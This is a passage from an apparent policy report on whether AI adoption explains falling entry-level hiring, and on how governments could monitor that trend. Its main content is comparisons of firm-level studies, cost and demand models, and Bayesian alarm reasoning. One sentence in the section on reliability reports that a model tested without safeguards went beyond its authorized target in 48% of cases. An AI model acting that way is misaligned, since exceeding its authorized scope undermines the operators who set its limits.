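Kharazian and colleagues, who work for the payments company Ramp and for Revelio Labs, found the opposite of what Hosseini and Lichtinger found. They matched the card and bill payments of 21,559 US firms to online profiles of the firms' employees. They counted a firm as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. They compared adopters with firms that adopted later, because firms that never adopted were already growing more slowly.

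Among the third of adopters that spent the most on AI per employee, about $34 a month, total headcount was 10.2% higher over the two years after adoption and entry-level headcount was 12.0% higher. Among the other two-thirds, which spent about $3, neither changed significantly.

The headcount gains at heavy spenders are probably too large for AI to have caused them. The average heavy spender had 27 employees and spent $34 a month on AI for each, or about $11,000 a year. A 10% rise in headcount would add nearly three employees, who would cost about $340,000 a year at these firms' average salary. The estimated gain had reached 57% by the 24th month. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the same doubt that such modest spending could produce such large growth.

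A simpler explanation is that growing companies buy AI and hire people at the same time. About a third of adopters had venture capital backing, compared with a tenth of firms that never adopted. A start-up that has just raised money can afford both software subscriptions and new staff. Kharazian and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing adopters with firms that adopted later, but among heavy spenders the headcounts of these two groups already differed significantly in 3 of the 11 months they checked before adoption.

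"Heavy" spending is also relative, as the top third of firms spent about $400 per employee a year. In an Atlanta Fed survey (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend at most $200 per employee in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. In HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, Kharazian called many firms' adoption "pretty minimal", with a few chatbot subscriptions.

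The light spenders matter more for total employment because they averaged 193 employees and had about 95% of all the adopters' workers. Entry-level workers' share of their staff fell by 0.5 percentage points after adoption, a small but statistically significant change. Heavy spenders' entry-level share rose by 1.1 points, but they had only about 10 entry-level employees each, so a 12% increase in that number is little more than one person per firm.

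Headcount data can also miss changes in the work that firms buy from outside. In a separate 2026 study of Ramp payments, Stevens found that firms that had spent the most on online freelancers before ChatGPT later adopted AI more heavily and cut their spending on freelancers. Each dollar cut from freelance spending was associated with about three cents more spending on AI. More than half of the firms that hired freelancers in 2022 had stopped by 2025, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*. This is more direct evidence of substitution than the headcount data, but freelancers are not necessarily beginners, and firms can end a freelance contract much more easily than a job.

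### Sweden, France and other countries

The other European studies mostly compare occupations, so they help show whether the gap exists outside the United States but provide less evidence about adoption. Lodefalk and colleagues found a 5.5% relative fall in young workers' employment in Sweden, mainly from reduced hiring. The change in separations was about a quarter as large as the change in hires. The researchers know how exposed each job is to AI but not which employers use it.

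Lodefalk and colleagues cite a Finnish study by Kauhanen and Rouvinen that used similar records and nearly the same method but found no comparable decline. When they gave their own Swedish sample Finland's mix of industries and occupations and used the Finnish study's exposure score, the Swedish decline hardly changed. The difference between the two countries therefore seems real, perhaps because vocational training leads young Finns into less exposed jobs.

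*Generative AI*, a Banque de France study published in October 2026 by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that hiring of young people on permanent contracts had fallen more in the French occupations most exposed to AI since late 2022. Contract terminations also fell. Total employment at firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from that at other firms. Intensive users may still hire fewer beginners, since a firm can replace young recruits with experienced ones and keep the same total. Genre and Parpais, also writing for the Banque de France, report that two-thirds of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions.

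The pattern of less hiring without many dismissals appears elsewhere too:

- **United Kingdom:** Hosseini and Lichtinger list a 2025 study by Klein Teeselink and colleagues among those that link AI to falls in junior employment.
- **Ireland:** A government report found that adjustment to AI had come mainly through hiring and entry, not displacement of existing workers, according to Gizmodo.
- **Canada:** The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* found little evidence of a large effect, but some signs that certain people have more difficulty finding work in the most exposed occupations.

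### Why the studies disagree

| Country | Study | Data | Measure of AI adoption | Result for young or junior workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Online profiles and postings, 281,111 firms, to March 2025 | Firm has advertised for an AI specialist | Junior employment about 9% lower after six quarters |
| United States | Kharazian and colleagues | Payments and online profiles, 21,559 firms, to February 2026 | At least $100 a month on AI for three months | Entry-level headcount 12% higher at heavy spenders, no significant change at light ones |
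| Denmark | Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of 25,000 workers linked to official records, to December 2024 | Workers say their employer encourages chatbots | No difference in early-career share |
| Sweden | Lodefalk and colleagues | Employers' monthly tax declarations, to early 2025 | None; compares occupations within employers | Employment at ages 22–25 down 5.5% in exposed jobs |
| France | Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hires, terminations and firms' reported AI use | Firm reports intensive use, compared on total employment only | Fewer permanent hires in exposed occupations |
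| Finland | Kauhanen and Rouvinen | Population records | None; compares occupations | No comparable decline |

Job protection does not explain the pattern. Denmark, where hiring and firing cost about as little as in the United States, shows no difference between adopters and other workplaces. Sweden, where employers must generally dismiss the newest staff first, shows a clear decline in exposed jobs. If strict rules stopped firms from adjusting, the effect should be smaller in Sweden than in Denmark. Protection could encourage employers to adjust by hiring less, but American firms adjust in the same way without it.

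Timing explains more of the difference between the Danish result and later evidence than between the Danish result and Hosseini and Lichtinger's. The Danish records stop in December 2024, before companies made much use of AI agents and before the gap appeared in the US household survey, so newer data could change the result. But the fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found in the US had already reached 9% by mid-2024, while the Danish estimates rule out a fall of more than about 4% (a third of a percentage point on a share of about 8%).

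The Swedish and Danish results are compatible. In both countries, young people have lost ground in occupations exposed to AI. Only the Danish researchers could check whether the loss was larger at firms that had adopted AI, and it was not. A Swedish study that identified adopters might find the same.

The two American studies conflict even though both define juniors as workers in Revelio's two lowest levels. The likeliest reason is that they count different firms as adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger's adopters average 546 employees, and their sample excludes many of the smallest firms because it leaves out any that filled fewer than 20 positions between 2021 and early 2025. The heavy spenders in the Ramp data are mostly small, fast-growing companies. Established firms may be moving towards experienced staff while start-ups hire at every level. The small drop in the entry-level share at Ramp's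 larger, lighter spenders is consistent with that.

Even if adoption caused the whole fall in junior employment that Hosseini and Lichtinger measured, it would explain little of the national gap. Adopters have 16% of the jobs in their sample and a smaller share of the junior ones, so a 9% fall at these firms would lower total junior employment by less than 1.5% (0.16 × 0.09). The effect on exposed jobs would be larger, because adopters employ more people in them, but still only a few percent. The kept-pace gap among workers aged 22 to 25 was 15% by July 2025. AI could explain most of that gap only if firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger count as non-adopters also cut entry-level hiring because they were using AI informally or expected to use it soon.

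## What a hiring gap says about AI capability

Even if AI caused part of the gap, the size of the gap would not show how capable AI is. A model may be able to do beginners' work long before any employer hires fewer beginners. First, the model has to be reliable enough to use, and employers have to adopt it, reorganise work around it and decide that they need fewer people. Lower prices may also bring in enough extra business to keep beginners in work.

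Suppose AI can do 40% of beginners' work, employers trust it with half of that, and 40% of employers use it. It then replaces 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8% of the work. It would also replace 8% if it could do 80% of the work but only 20% of employers used it. The employment figures would be identical in both cases, although AI is twice as capable in the second.

### Reliability

Benchmark scores depend heavily on the software around a model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test run by the ARC Prize Foundation, with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with a set-up the foundation calls a Provider Adapter, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report. An employer who buys the same model could get either level of performance.

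Results also vary from one attempt to the next. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the hardest part of the research institute's mathematics benchmark. The model solved six of the 48 problems in each run and eight different problems across the two. A mathematician can make good use of a model that is occasionally right, because one correct proof is enough, but an insurer needs nearly every letter to be right.

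A simple cost comparison shows why this matters for hiring. Suppose a beginner takes an hour, at $30, to prepare a document, and a senior colleague on $90 an hour spends ten minutes checking it. The document costs $45. If a model drafts it at no cost, the senior colleague still spends $15 worth of time on the check, and has to spend an hour writing the document whenever the draft is unusable:

cost with AI = $15 + $90 × failure rate

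| Share of drafts that fail | Cost per document with AI | Cheaper than the beginner ($45)? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $60 | No |
| 33% | $45 | Equal |
| 10% | $24 | Yes |
| 1% | $15.90 | Yes |

The model can improve from useless to right two-thirds of the time without giving the employer a reason to hire fewer beginners. A small further improvement provides that reason. After that, cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% saves only about $8 more. Hiring for this kind of work would therefore fall suddenly at a point that depends on wages and the cost of mistakes, and progress before or after that point would hardly affect it.

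Employers also need a model to stay within its instructions. In a test that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. An improvement like that may increase adoption more than a higher score on a hard exam.

### Adoption

Companies take time to start using new tools. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* gives two dates for each generation of AI, one for when the first product became widely available and one for when people began using such products widely at work. The average exposure score across occupations was 12 out of 100 before generative AI.

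| Generation | First release | Wide use at work | Average exposure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| AI agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

The score averages three ratings of each task: how much time AI could save, how much of the task it could finish without a person, and how little of the task is work where people keep an advantage. Agents raise the second rating most. It is probably the most important of the three for beginners' jobs, because a tool that only saves time still needs someone to use it.

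The payroll data run to June 2026, so they cover only about six months of widespread agent use. Because employment in an age group responds to hiring with a delay, a 20% cut in hiring that began in January 2026 would have shrunk the young workforce by only 2.5% to 4.5% by the end of June.

AI's capabilities also explain only part of who uses it. Dominski and colleagues compared their exposure scores with a national survey that asks workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs. Across 141 occupations, the increase in exposure since before chatbots accounts for about half of the variation in use. Exposure rose almost equally for software developers and web developers, by 57 and 56 points, but 79% of software developers used AI, compared with 43% of web developers. In one group of food preparation workers, exposure rose by 9 points and 35% reported using AI. Some of these figures come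 from small samples, because the researchers included any occupation with at least 20 respondents.

Surveys disagree on how many firms use AI. Recent estimates range from at most 20% in the Census Bureau survey to 88% in a McKinsey figure, up from 55% in 2023, quoted in Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *Research* (2026). The same page cites a Gallup poll from late 2025 in which 49% of US workers said they never used AI in their job. A firm can truthfully say it uses AI if one person in marketing uses a chatbot, but that would have little effect on hiring.

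Adoption can also fall. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab collects surveys of individuals and firms. Most show rising AI use at work, but some recent ones show a decline. If firms try a tool and drop it because it disappoints them, they may start hiring beginners again, even though the models have not become less capable.

### Redesigned jobs

An employer can use AI for much of a beginner's old work and still employ the beginner. A junior accountant who used to spend three days a week on data entry may now spend one day checking the software's entries and two days talking to clients. The occupation and headcount stay the same, so the payroll data doesn't change.

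Wang and colleagues found that this kind of change accounted for nearly two-fifths of the fall in AI-exposed work in US job postings from late 2023. The average amount of exposed work in postings rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. A fixed exposure score is therefore an awkward basis for judging capability, because models kept improving during those months while employers first asked for less of the work AI is good at and then for somewhat more.

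Senior jobs changed earlier than junior ones. About 71% of the change in exposure among senior postings came from employers advertising a different mix of jobs, while the change among junior postings was split more evenly between the mix of jobs and the tasks involved. A headcount measure would capture changes in the mix of jobs better than changes in tasks, so it could miss much of what employers have done to junior work.

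The Strada Institute for the Future of Work surveyed 1,498 executives and senior talent leaders at US employers in March 2026. More than 40% said AI had increased the amount of analysis and judgement in entry-level jobs, and a similar share said it had reduced routine administrative tasks. Firms that cut entry-level hiring because of AI tended to use it to automate routine tasks, while firms that expanded hiring tended to use it to give beginners more complex work. This agrees with the Stanford finding that employment of young workers falls where AI is heavily used for automation. But the managers were describing their own decisions, and those at growing firms are likely to describe their use of AI more favourably than those at shrinking ones.

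### How demand can reverse the signal

When AI lets each worker produce more, a firm needs fewer workers for the same output, but it can also charge less and sell more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that higher productivity can therefore raise or lower employment in an occupation. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose labour is the only input, prices follow costs, and AI raises output per worker by *g*. Each unit needs about *g* less labour, so its price falls by about *g* and customers buy about *e* × *g* more. The two effects on employment combine to give:

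change in employment ≈ (*e* − 1) × *g*

If AI raises output per worker by 20%, employment falls by about 10% with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 10% with an elasticity of 1.5. (The exact figures are −8.7% and +9.5%, because the formula is an approximation for small changes.) A company probably won't order a second set of annual accounts just because accounts have become cheaper, but it may well commission software it could not previously afford. AI could be equally good at both kinds of work and reduce employment in one while raising it in the other. If exposed occupations were split evenly between the two, their total employment would barely change.

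Real firms have other costs, such as rent and equipment. If labour makes up a share *s* of costs, a productivity gain lowers the price by only *s* × *g*, and the formula becomes (*s* × *e* − 1) × *g*. With labour at 60% of costs and an elasticity of 1.5, a 20% productivity gain lowers employment by 2% instead of raising it by 10%. Employment grows only if the elasticity exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The response is also weaker when firms keep part of the saving as profit, because prices fall less.

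The effect on hiring can also reverse over time. A firm can reduce hiring as soon as it needs less labour, while customers may take years to find uses for cheaper services. The gap could then widen at first and close later, with no change in what AI can do.

The Stanford lab warns that its exposure measures do not account for how demand responds to lower prices. National statistics also do not yet show a large *g*. In its June 2026 research note, the lab tracked total factor productivity, the output growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain, and found no break from recent levels. Large gains in a few occupations could still be too small to show up in a national average.

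Comparing young and older workers in the same occupation removes much of the demand problem. Suppose a consultancy report takes ten hours of junior time at $30 an hour and ten hours of senior time at $70 an hour, so its price is $1,000. If free AI tools cut the work to seven junior hours and nine senior hours, the price falls to $840. The table shows how total hours change as customers respond.

| Elasticity | Reports sold | Junior hours | Senior hours | Junior hours relative to senior |
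|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +9% | −24% | −2% | −22% |
| 1.5 | +30% | −9% | +17% | −22% |
| 2.5 | +55% | +8% | +39% | −22% |

Junior employment can rise or fall with demand, but it always falls 22% relative to senior employment, because extra sales raise both by the same proportion. The kept-pace gap compares young people in different occupations, so demand affects it. A triple difference, which also compares young workers with older ones, is a better guide to whether AI is replacing beginners in particular. It would not detect AI that replaced juniors and seniors equally, and if juniors and seniors worked on different products, the demand effects would not cancel out.

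### Hiring on expectations

Because employers hire beginners partly for what they will contribute later, a forecast about AI can stop a hire before AI does any of the work. The trainee in the earlier example costs $60,000 a year and brings $45,000 of routine work and $25,000 of later benefit. If the employer believes AI will halve the later benefit, the total drops from $70,000 to $57,500, below the trainee's cost, and the firm doesn't hire. In this case the hiring gap reflects the employer's opinion about future models. If that opinion is wrong, hiring should eventually recover.

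Employers have heard many such forecasts. Wang and colleagues mention senior executives at Anthropic, Amazon and Ford who publicly linked AI to possible cuts in office jobs, but caution that these remarks are not systematic evidence. Fairlie and Wu quote Larry Fink, chief executive of the investment company BlackRock, who feared unemployment among new graduates could reach its highest level in years even without a recession.

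Employers are less gloomy about their own plans. In the Strada survey, nearly three times as many talent leaders expected AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026 as expected AI to reduce it. Similarly, executives forecast small headcount cuts to Barrero and colleagues, and employers in the experiment kept their hiring plans after seeing what AI could do. A widespread hiring freeze based purely on expectations therefore looks unlikely, although a few large graduate recruiters could have a noticeable effect on their own.

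The Strada figures probably make hiring look better than it is. Among employers that had at least explored AI, 46% said their entry-level hiring rose in 2025, when the national hires rate stayed near its lowest level in a decade. Strada weighted the answers to represent US employers with at least five staff, most of which are small. A bank that cancels 2,000 graduate places could remove more jobs than hundreds of firms create by adding one person each. The survey also covers all entry-level jobs, including those that AI hardly affects.

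### Blaming AI for other cuts

Firms can also cite AI for cuts they made for other reasons. A chief executive who is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. This affects evidence based on stated reasons, such as layoff announcements and surveys, but not the kept-pace gap, which is based on job counts. Expectations are the more serious problem for the gap because they change how many people employers hire.

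In confidential surveys, employers seldom blame AI for falling entry-level hiring. Of the employers in the Strada survey who expected it to fall, only 16% named AI as the main cause, and economic conditions were the most common answer. But managers may not know the real reason. If a team copes with an unfilled post because everyone uses a chatbot, the manager may attribute the vacancy to a tight budget.

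Workers' own accounts are limited in a different way, mainly because nobody can report losing a job that an employer never advertised. In a summer 2026 YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 9% said they had received a promotion or other advancement related to AI, and 6% said they had found a kind of job that did not exist before AI (SmarterArticles, *AI and the Jobs Never Posted*, 2026). Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, so the true figure could easily be 2% or 4%. The survey is useful evidence on dismissals but provides almost none on entry-level hiring.

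### The gap beside benchmark scores

Between July 2025 and June 2026, the kept-pace gap grew from 15% to 19%. Over roughly the same period, AI systems went from solving almost none of the problems in one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks to solving nearly all of them.

Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, most of them written by professors and postdoctoral researchers. The best score that month was 6.3%, by OpenAI's o4-mini, and most leading models scored zero, according to Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025). GPT-5 Pro reached 13% in autumn 2025. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31% by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and Epoch had declared the benchmark saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics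 has fallen!* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

The improvement was real, though the benchmark changed along the way. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Even if no model could have solved any of those 19 problems, a model could still have scored 62% in 2025, so the errors explain little of why the score was only 6%. OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private in the original version. But GPT-5.2 Pro solved half of the 20 problems OpenAI had not seen and 18% of the other 28.

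A score on this scale cannot be converted into an amount of work. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on another mathematics test because its problems were easier.

Research mathematics is also very different from what most employers ask beginners to do. In FrontierMath, each question is fully specified, the answer is a short piece of code, and a program checks it. A trainee often has to find out what the client wants, and there is no answer key to check the work against.

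Tests closer to office work show progress too:

- **Professional tasks:** Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which AI systems matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time on GDPval, OpenAI's test of economically valuable tasks. OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra, so that model has no direct comparison.
- **Using a computer:** On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.
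- **Length of task:** The research organisation METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it was a little over two hours. *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates that this length was growing about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024.

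If task length grew tenfold a year, it would grow about eightfold in the eleven months when the gap grew by four points. But a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs, as the document example showed, and the post's author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027.

Which model ranks best also depends on the measure. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that Astra ranked first on Epoch's overall index and set a record in mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Employers of programmers and statisticians could reasonably draw different conclusions from the same month's releases.

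AI usage is far behind capability even in computer and mathematical occupations, where Massenkoff and McCrory found that people used Claude for only a third of tasks. The gap in young people's employment is probably more like a usage figure than a benchmark score, because both the gap and usage depend on what people do with AI.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept-pace gap | 15%, July 2025 | 19%, June 2026 |
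| Best FrontierMath Tier 4 score | 6.3%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026 |
| Average exposure score in Dominski and colleagues | 36, from January 2025 | 45, from January 2026 |
| OSWorld 2.0 score | 65.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra |

Even the four-point rise in the gap may have nothing to do with better models, since a single lasting cut in hiring in late 2022 could have produced almost all of it.

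Software gives a sharper test, because AI improved quickly there and employers hire many beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the best AI score on a software engineering benchmark rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But almost half of the fall in young software engineers' employment recorded by 2025 had already happened by the first half of 2023, when AI systems failed almost every problem on that benchmark. The capability that the benchmark measures cannot explain that early fall, though expectations or simple coding assistants might account for some of it. The CPS results are consistent with this, since technical jobs, where AI improved most, contributed little to the decline in young workers.

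### What the gap can measure

If researchers can work out how much of the hiring gap AI caused, they will know how far employers have replaced young recruits with AI, after taking account of reliability, adoption and demand. No benchmark measures this. A high exam score doesn't mean a model will replace anyone, and even a mediocre model may replace thousands of call-centre recruits if it is cheap and the calls are simple.

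Changes in hiring are more informative than the level of employment, which still reflects decisions made several years ago. If AI agents are replacing beginners, hiring of young workers should have started to fall faster in 2026 relative to hiring of older workers in the same occupations, and the fall should be largest where automation use is high. A wider gap without these signs could come from weak demand or a longer hiring slump.

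A gap that stays the same is weak evidence that AI has stopped improving. Further progress may now save employers little, or demand may have grown enough to offset the labour that models save. A wider gap does not necessarily mean better models either, because firms could be adopting tools that have existed for a year.

Payroll records can only reflect AI that employers can get and want to use, so the hiring gap will always trail what the strongest systems can do. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, some with help from mathematicians, solved dozens of open mathematical problems within a few months. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems. Other employers could not have replaced anyone with those models, because Anthropic had not released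 them.

Entry-level hiring is an even weaker indicator of dangerous abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but very few entry-level jobs involve breaking into computer systems. A model could become able to help with a serious cyberattack while the number of junior accountants, receptionists and programmers stayed the same.

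## How governments could use the indicator

A hiring gap is a poor guide to how capable AI is, but governments can still use it. They need to know early that young people are struggling to start careers, and why, because different causes call for different help. The gap shows the struggle reasonably well, but whether it also points to AI as the cause depends on the state of the labour market at the time.

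### What governments can watch now

Governments could use four regularly updated series. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its dashboard of ADP payroll data every month. Researchers calculate the gap themselves from two sets of official statistics, the QWI and the CPS. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) counts new unemployment insurance claims by the AI exposure of the job each claimant lost.

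| Source | How soon it appears | Detail | Known bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford–ADP dashboard | Monthly, one to two months behind | Age, sex and more than 730 occupations | Only firms with five unbroken years of ADP records, so no start-ups or closures; too many office jobs |
| CPS | Monthly, within weeks | Age, occupation, and people without jobs | Few young people in any one occupation; shifting population weights; no survey in October 2025 |
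| QWI | Quarterly, nine months to a year behind | Age, industry, state, hires and separations | No occupations; deliberate noise to protect confidentiality |
| California tracker | Monthly, about two weeks behind | Occupation, age, education, industry and region | Misses people who do not or cannot claim, including many young workers; claimants report their own occupations |

The dashboard's October 2026 update shows why governments should not watch the gap alone. It gives these annual growth rates for employment of workers aged 22 to 25:

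| Exposure quintile and period | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed, since November 2022 | −4.5% | −2.5% |
| Least exposed, since November 2022 | +1.3% | +2.7% |
| Most exposed, past year | −5.4% | −3.1% |
| Least exposed, past year | −3.6% | +1.1% |

Among young women, employment growth in the jobs most exposed to AI has trailed growth in the least exposed jobs by an average of 5.8 points a year since November 2022, but by only 1.8 points in the past year. The gap grew more slowly because young women also began to lose the least exposed jobs. Someone who followed only the gap would have seen an improvement, even though young women's employment was falling faster in both groups. A useful monitor therefore has to publish the figures for each group as well as the gap.

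The dashboard uses firms with five years of continuous records, and the lab moves this window forward every month. The base month, November 2022, will drop out of the window in late 2027, so the lab will need to lengthen the window or choose another base. The lab also plans to expand and reweight the sample, which should make the figures more representative but could make them jump for reasons unrelated to hiring.

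A headcount takes time to reflect a change in hiring, and this delay matters more than publication delays. If employers cut their hiring of beginners by a fifth tomorrow, the ageing arithmetic implies that employment in the age group would be 5% to 8% lower after a year than it would otherwise have been, and 10% to 13% lower after two. The CPS is published within weeks, but it can reliably detect only shortfalls of about 11% or more, so it could take two years to register the cut. The QWI count hires directly and would record the cut in the first quarter, but the Census Bureau would publish that quarter's data up to a year later. Faster counts of hires would therefore help governments more than another headcount.

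### How often an alarm would be false

Young workers in exposed industries fell behind by nearly the same amount after the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions as they have recently. A government can use Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, to work out how much such a reading should change its mind:

odds after the reading = odds before × (chance of the reading if AI is a major cause / chance of the reading if it is not)

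Suppose the government initially sees a 20% chance that AI is a major cause of weak entry-level hiring, and treats a triple difference of −0.16 or lower as an alarm. The probabilities below are invented, but Meng and Chen's results give a rough basis for two of them. In ordinary periods, the central 95% of their readings went no lower than −0.084, so false alarms should be rare, and 5% is a cautious estimate of their probability. Both earlier recessions would have set off the alarm, so a 60% chance of an alarm in a recession is plausible, though two recessions are a small sample.

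| | Ordinary year | Hiring slump |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if AI is a major cause | 60% | 80% |
| Chance of an alarm if it is not | 5% | 60% |
| True alarms in 1,000 cases (200 with AI as a major cause) | 120 | 160 |
| False alarms in 1,000 cases (800 without) | 40 | 480 |
| Belief in AI after an alarm | 120/160 = 75% | 160/640 = 25% |

In an ordinary year, the alarm raises a government's belief from 20% to 75%. In a slump, the belief rises only to 25%, because slumps produce the same reading without AI. A government that started at 50% would also see a large difference, ending at 92% in an ordinary year and 57% in a slump.

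The United States in late 2026 is between the two cases. Hiring is as slow as it was in 2013 and 2014, but there has been no recession, and Meng and Chen count those years as ordinary. The comparison is loose because hiring was then recovering from a much worse level. If the government thinks there is a 70% chance that today's market behaves like a past slump, the alarm raises its belief from 20% to 30%.

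The gap is about the same size as in 2008–09, but the current slump is milder, so the similarity does not count against an AI effect. It would if the two slumps were equally severe, because AI should then have made the gap larger than it was in 2008–09.

Checking the indicator more often produces more false alarms. With a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, twelve independent checks would give a 46% chance of at least one. Monthly readings overlap, so the real figure is lower, but trying several exposure scores and age groups raises it. A government should therefore choose the measure, the age group and the alarm level before it sees the data.

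California's tracker shows how easily a monthly reading can mislead. For September 2026, claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly after seasonal adjustment, but the unadjusted three-month average fell by 4.4% on one exposure measure and 9.1% on the other. The lab considered the increase within the normal range.

### Adding a second signal

A second signal helps if it is much more likely to appear when AI is a major cause than when it isn't. One candidate is a larger fall in employment among young workers in occupations where AI is often used to automate tasks. Suppose this pattern appears 80% of the time when AI is a major cause and 30% of the time when it isn't. It could appear without AI because work that people can hand to a chatbot may also be easy to send abroad. Another candidate is a larger fall in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI than at similar firms that don't. Suppose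 this appears 60% of the time when AI is a major cause and 15% of the time when it isn't. These figures are also invented.

| Evidence | Belief in AI, ordinary year | Belief in AI, hiring slump |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm alone | 75% | 25% |
| Alarm, and a larger fall where automation use is high | 89% | 47% |
| Alarm, and no such pattern | 46% | 9% |
| Alarm, and a larger fall at firms that adopt AI | 92% | 57% |
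| Alarm, and no difference between firms | 59% | 14% |

In a slump, the second signal, a difference between firms, changes the estimated probability that AI is a major cause more than the alarm does. If both the automation pattern and the difference between firms appeared, and the two signals were independent, that probability would reach 78%. But firms that send routine work abroad may also adopt AI early, so one hidden cause could produce both signals. If a difference between firms appeared 40% of the time when the automation pattern was already present and AI was not a major cause, the probability would reach only 57%.

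The evidence is mixed. The automation pattern is clear in the ADP sample, but when Meng and Chen looked for it in the CPS, their estimate was imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends. Studies that compare firms that use AI with other firms disagree. Official data on which firms use AI would probably do more to settle the question than refining the gap further.

### What else to measure

Iscenko and Curto Millet, the Google economists who blame interest rates for the gap, nevertheless want governments and researchers to keep watching for AI effects. They recommend five things to monitor or study:

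- pay as well as employment, because weaker demand for beginners should affect both
- job postings as well as employment, because postings change first
- several measures of AI exposure and use, because they do not always agree
- the mechanisms that connect exposure to jobs, because a more productive occupation doesn't necessarily shrink
- new kinds of work, and changes in the tasks that people do within each occupation and level of seniority

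There is already weak evidence on the first of these. Meng and Chen used the QWI to compare the earnings of new recruits who stayed for at least a full quarter, which leaves out people whose jobs ended quickly. Young recruits' earnings rose by about 1% in exposed industries and 5% in others. Subtracting the same difference for older recruits leaves a shortfall of 2.7%, which could be due to chance.

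The last item is the hardest to collect, but it may be the most important if employers mainly redesign jobs. No regular official series tracks the tasks of junior staff in enough detail to provide it.

Meng and Chen want records from employers themselves, because the public data can't separate several ways of shrinking a young workforce. Each leaves a different trace:

| What the employer does | Record that would show it |
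|---|---|
| Freezes hiring | Vacancies and the number of people who accept and start |
| Leaves departures unfilled | Whether the employer replaces each person who leaves |
| Dismisses people or does not renew contracts | Reasons for leaving, time in the job and contract renewals |
| Trains fewer beginners | Training and promotion records |

They add that researchers should link these records to AI use measured before the employer's decision. Otherwise, if a firm cut graduate hiring in January and bought an AI system in June, AI would appear to have caused the cut.

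Unemployment insurance claims can help with the third row. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) used the occupations people select when they file, and found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but the increase was not statistically significant.

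Claims did rise for some groups. Monthly claims from people with bachelor's degrees in highly exposed occupations rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from highly exposed occupations also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hyman and colleagues do not attribute the increase to AI because the technology industry was reversing its pandemic hiring at the time.

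The test of the method covered six large employers that had publicly linked mass layoffs to AI. Claims from these employers had been running at about 100 a week, then jumped in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people from highly exposed jobs. About 58% of the laid-off workers filed claims within ten weeks. The data therefore pick up layoffs quickly, but the test can't show whether the tracker separates AI layoffs from others, because a technology company that dismissed programmers after running out of money would probably produce the same spike.

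The tracker also barely captures the problem that the hiring gap measures. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise among young claimants, and the California Policy Lab leaves ages 16 to 25 off its chart because the numbers are too noisy. The tracker is most useful for warning that the problem is spreading from people who were never hired to people who already have jobs. In the October 2026 data, claims from highly exposed occupations were down 1% to 2% from the previous month, depending on the exposure measure.

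### Laws and official steps

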